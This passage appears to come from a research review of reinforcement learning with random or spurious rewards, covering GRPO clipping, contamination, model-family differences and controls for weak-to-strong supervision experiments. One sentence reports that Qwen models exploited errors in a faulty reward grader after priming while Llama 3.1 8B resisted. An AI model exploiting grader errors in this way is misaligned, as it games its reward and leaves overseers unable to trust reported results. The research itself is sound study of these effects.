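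Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math often writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest, which implies a starting score of about 49%. After training with any of the spurious rewards, around 90% or more of its answers included code. If each kind of answer had stayed equally accurate, a rise to 90% would have lifted the score to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even including code in every answer would have accounted for less than 12 of the 21.4 points gained, so the rest needs another explanation.

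A later version of the paper explains how random rewards can favour an existing habit. GRPO stops rewarding or punishing a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in the direction of the push. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but when a token's probability has drifted outside the limits, only pushes back towards the starting value count. A token with a starting probability of 0.85 can drift below its lower limit of 0.68, and then only upward pushes count. It can't exceed its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability is greater than 1, so there is no matching downward pressure. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

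### Contamination, prompts or prior ability?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the results to contamination. On newly generated arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at 5 steps that largely disappeared at 10. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorization, because the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500, and the correct rewards gave partial credit for near misses.

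Some of the gain on MATH-500 also reflects a low starting score. Qwen's official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, lowers the base model's accuracy considerably, and much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy the model has without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies when they compared the starting scores in several such papers, including this one, with official and standardised evaluations.

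Contamination can't be the whole explanation, since random rewards can help on questions that models haven't memorised. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark of unfamiliar rules. Neither model exactly completed any partial question from the benchmark's "Operation" category. The table gives changes in score, in percentage points, after training with each reward.

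| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +30.2 | +6.1 | +55.2 | +15.6 |
| Random | +16.7 | −5.7 | +26.4 | +8.8 |
| Format only | +14.5 | −1.0 | +10.0 | +8.4 |

The researchers conclude that random rewards help when a model can already solve many of the problems in at least one of several attempts. The Qwen result supports this, but the Llama result is weaker evidence. Judging by the scores, the test seems to have had 250 questions, so Llama's 8.8-point gain is only about twice the standard error. A reward for format alone also did nearly as well.

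*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a related explanation, that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. The paper argues that the clipping effect is too small to account for the gains, and it also reports gains outside the Qwen family.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) held the family and size fixed and varied only the amount of training. They applied GRPO to checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and tested them on newly generated word problems. At the end of the main pretraining phase, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points but random rewards by 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens (about 0.1% more) from a selected, higher-quality mixture, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points.

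The eight runs behind the second average varied widely, and the four that ended between 59% and 77.5% accounted for the gain. Across 12 checkpoints from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A family's apparent resistance to random rewards may thus depend on which checkpoint its developers released and how many runs the researchers tried.

Mao and colleagues also trained the two checkpoints on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more on average, so the difference can't come only from the quality of the answers it produced. In another test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, every score stayed between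 14.5% and 23%. Apparently, the instruction can be enough to start an improvement, even without a real question or a useful reward.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, calls the cause of the gain an open question because the studies differ in prompts, models and clipping. In all of the proposed explanations, however, the gain depends on what the model learned before this training.

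### How a useless signal can look like weak supervision

Suppose the random rewards had come from a weak supervisor that judged answers at random and scored 40% on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B would improve from about 49% to 71%, against a ceiling of about 78%. PGR would be 0.80, even though the rewards contained no information about which answers were right. Without any training, PGR would already be 0.24.

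Comparing the student with its own zero-shot score would not reveal the problem, because the student does improve. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, so recovery could grow with model size across a series of Qwen2.5 models even when the training signal contains no information.

The concern applies mainly to reinforcement learning and to written solutions. In ordinary classification, fine-tuning on random yes-or-no labels pulls the student's predictions towards 50%, and on QuaRTz, Pythia students whose supervisors performed at chance also scored at chance. Students can learn a format or a style of reasoning from written solutions even when the answers are wrong, as Yuan and colleagues' students did. Every pair in that comparison came from the Qwen2.5 family, so it's unclear whether a Llama student would gain as much.

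### Where families gave different results

Families have also differed in experiments without random rewards. Kordi and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent across families and attribute the limited transfer between difficulty levels to the data instead of the models. On GSM8K, however, Qwen2.5 models transferred better than Llama models. This exception matters because arithmetic word problems are a standard test in this literature. The Llama models may have had less to gain, learned poorly from solutions in that style, or had less training in mathematics than Qwen. Contamination may also explain part of Qwen's transfer. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

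Families may also respond differently to a faulty grader. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting errors in its reward even after researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist. A weak grader that looks safe with one family could therefore fail with another.

Some differences in these comparisons have causes other than the model family. *Mirage or Method?* compares a Qwen base model with an instruction-tuned Llama, so the models differ in tuning as well as family. In the experiment by Pikus and colleagues, easy problems helped Llama 3.1 8B much more than the Qwen3 models, but Llama also started from a lower score. Some findings have held in two families. For example, better supervisors produced more accurate students in both Pythia and GPT-2, and students improved over the course of pretraining in both Pythia and OLMo.

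### Controls for family effects

Adding a second family is most informative when researchers also cross the pairs. For example, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B could each supervise both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with base models throughout. The effect of shared ancestry would then be

average PGR of the two same-family pairs − average PGR of the two mixed pairs

Each supervisor and each student appears once in each average, so a general advantage of either family largely cancels out. A negative result would suggest that shared mistakes reduce recovery. PGR also depends on the width of the gap, so researchers would need to match the supervisors' accuracy, perhaps by stopping the better one's training early. They would repeat the comparison with larger students from both families to separate the effect of family from that of size. A trend in only one family would be weak evidence for a general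 effect of size.

Test items written or generated after the models' release rule out memorised answers. They should resemble the old items in subject and difficulty, or the comparison won't separate memory from skill. Changing the numbers in old questions is easier, but it wouldn't detect a model that had trained on similar variants. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when researchers change the numbers, which is compatible with both skill and training on near copies.

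The third control is to train another copy of the student on the same labels after shuffling them among the items. Shuffling preserves the format and the proportion of each answer but destroys the link between question and label. The score of this copy then replaces the zero-shot score as the baseline:

share gained from the labels' content = (student − shuffled-label student) / (strong ceiling − shuffled-label student)

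Random rewards can serve the same purpose in reinforcement learning. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the most common answer produced 93% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from the untrained model. The share falls to (27.1 − 21.4)/(29.1 − 21.4), or 74%, when measured from the model trained on random rewards. The second figure is a better estimate of what the majority labels contributed, but the gap between correct and random rewards is only 7.7 points, and each score has a sampling error of about 2. Researchers would also need to repeat this control with many seeds, because the results of random rewards can vary widely between runs.
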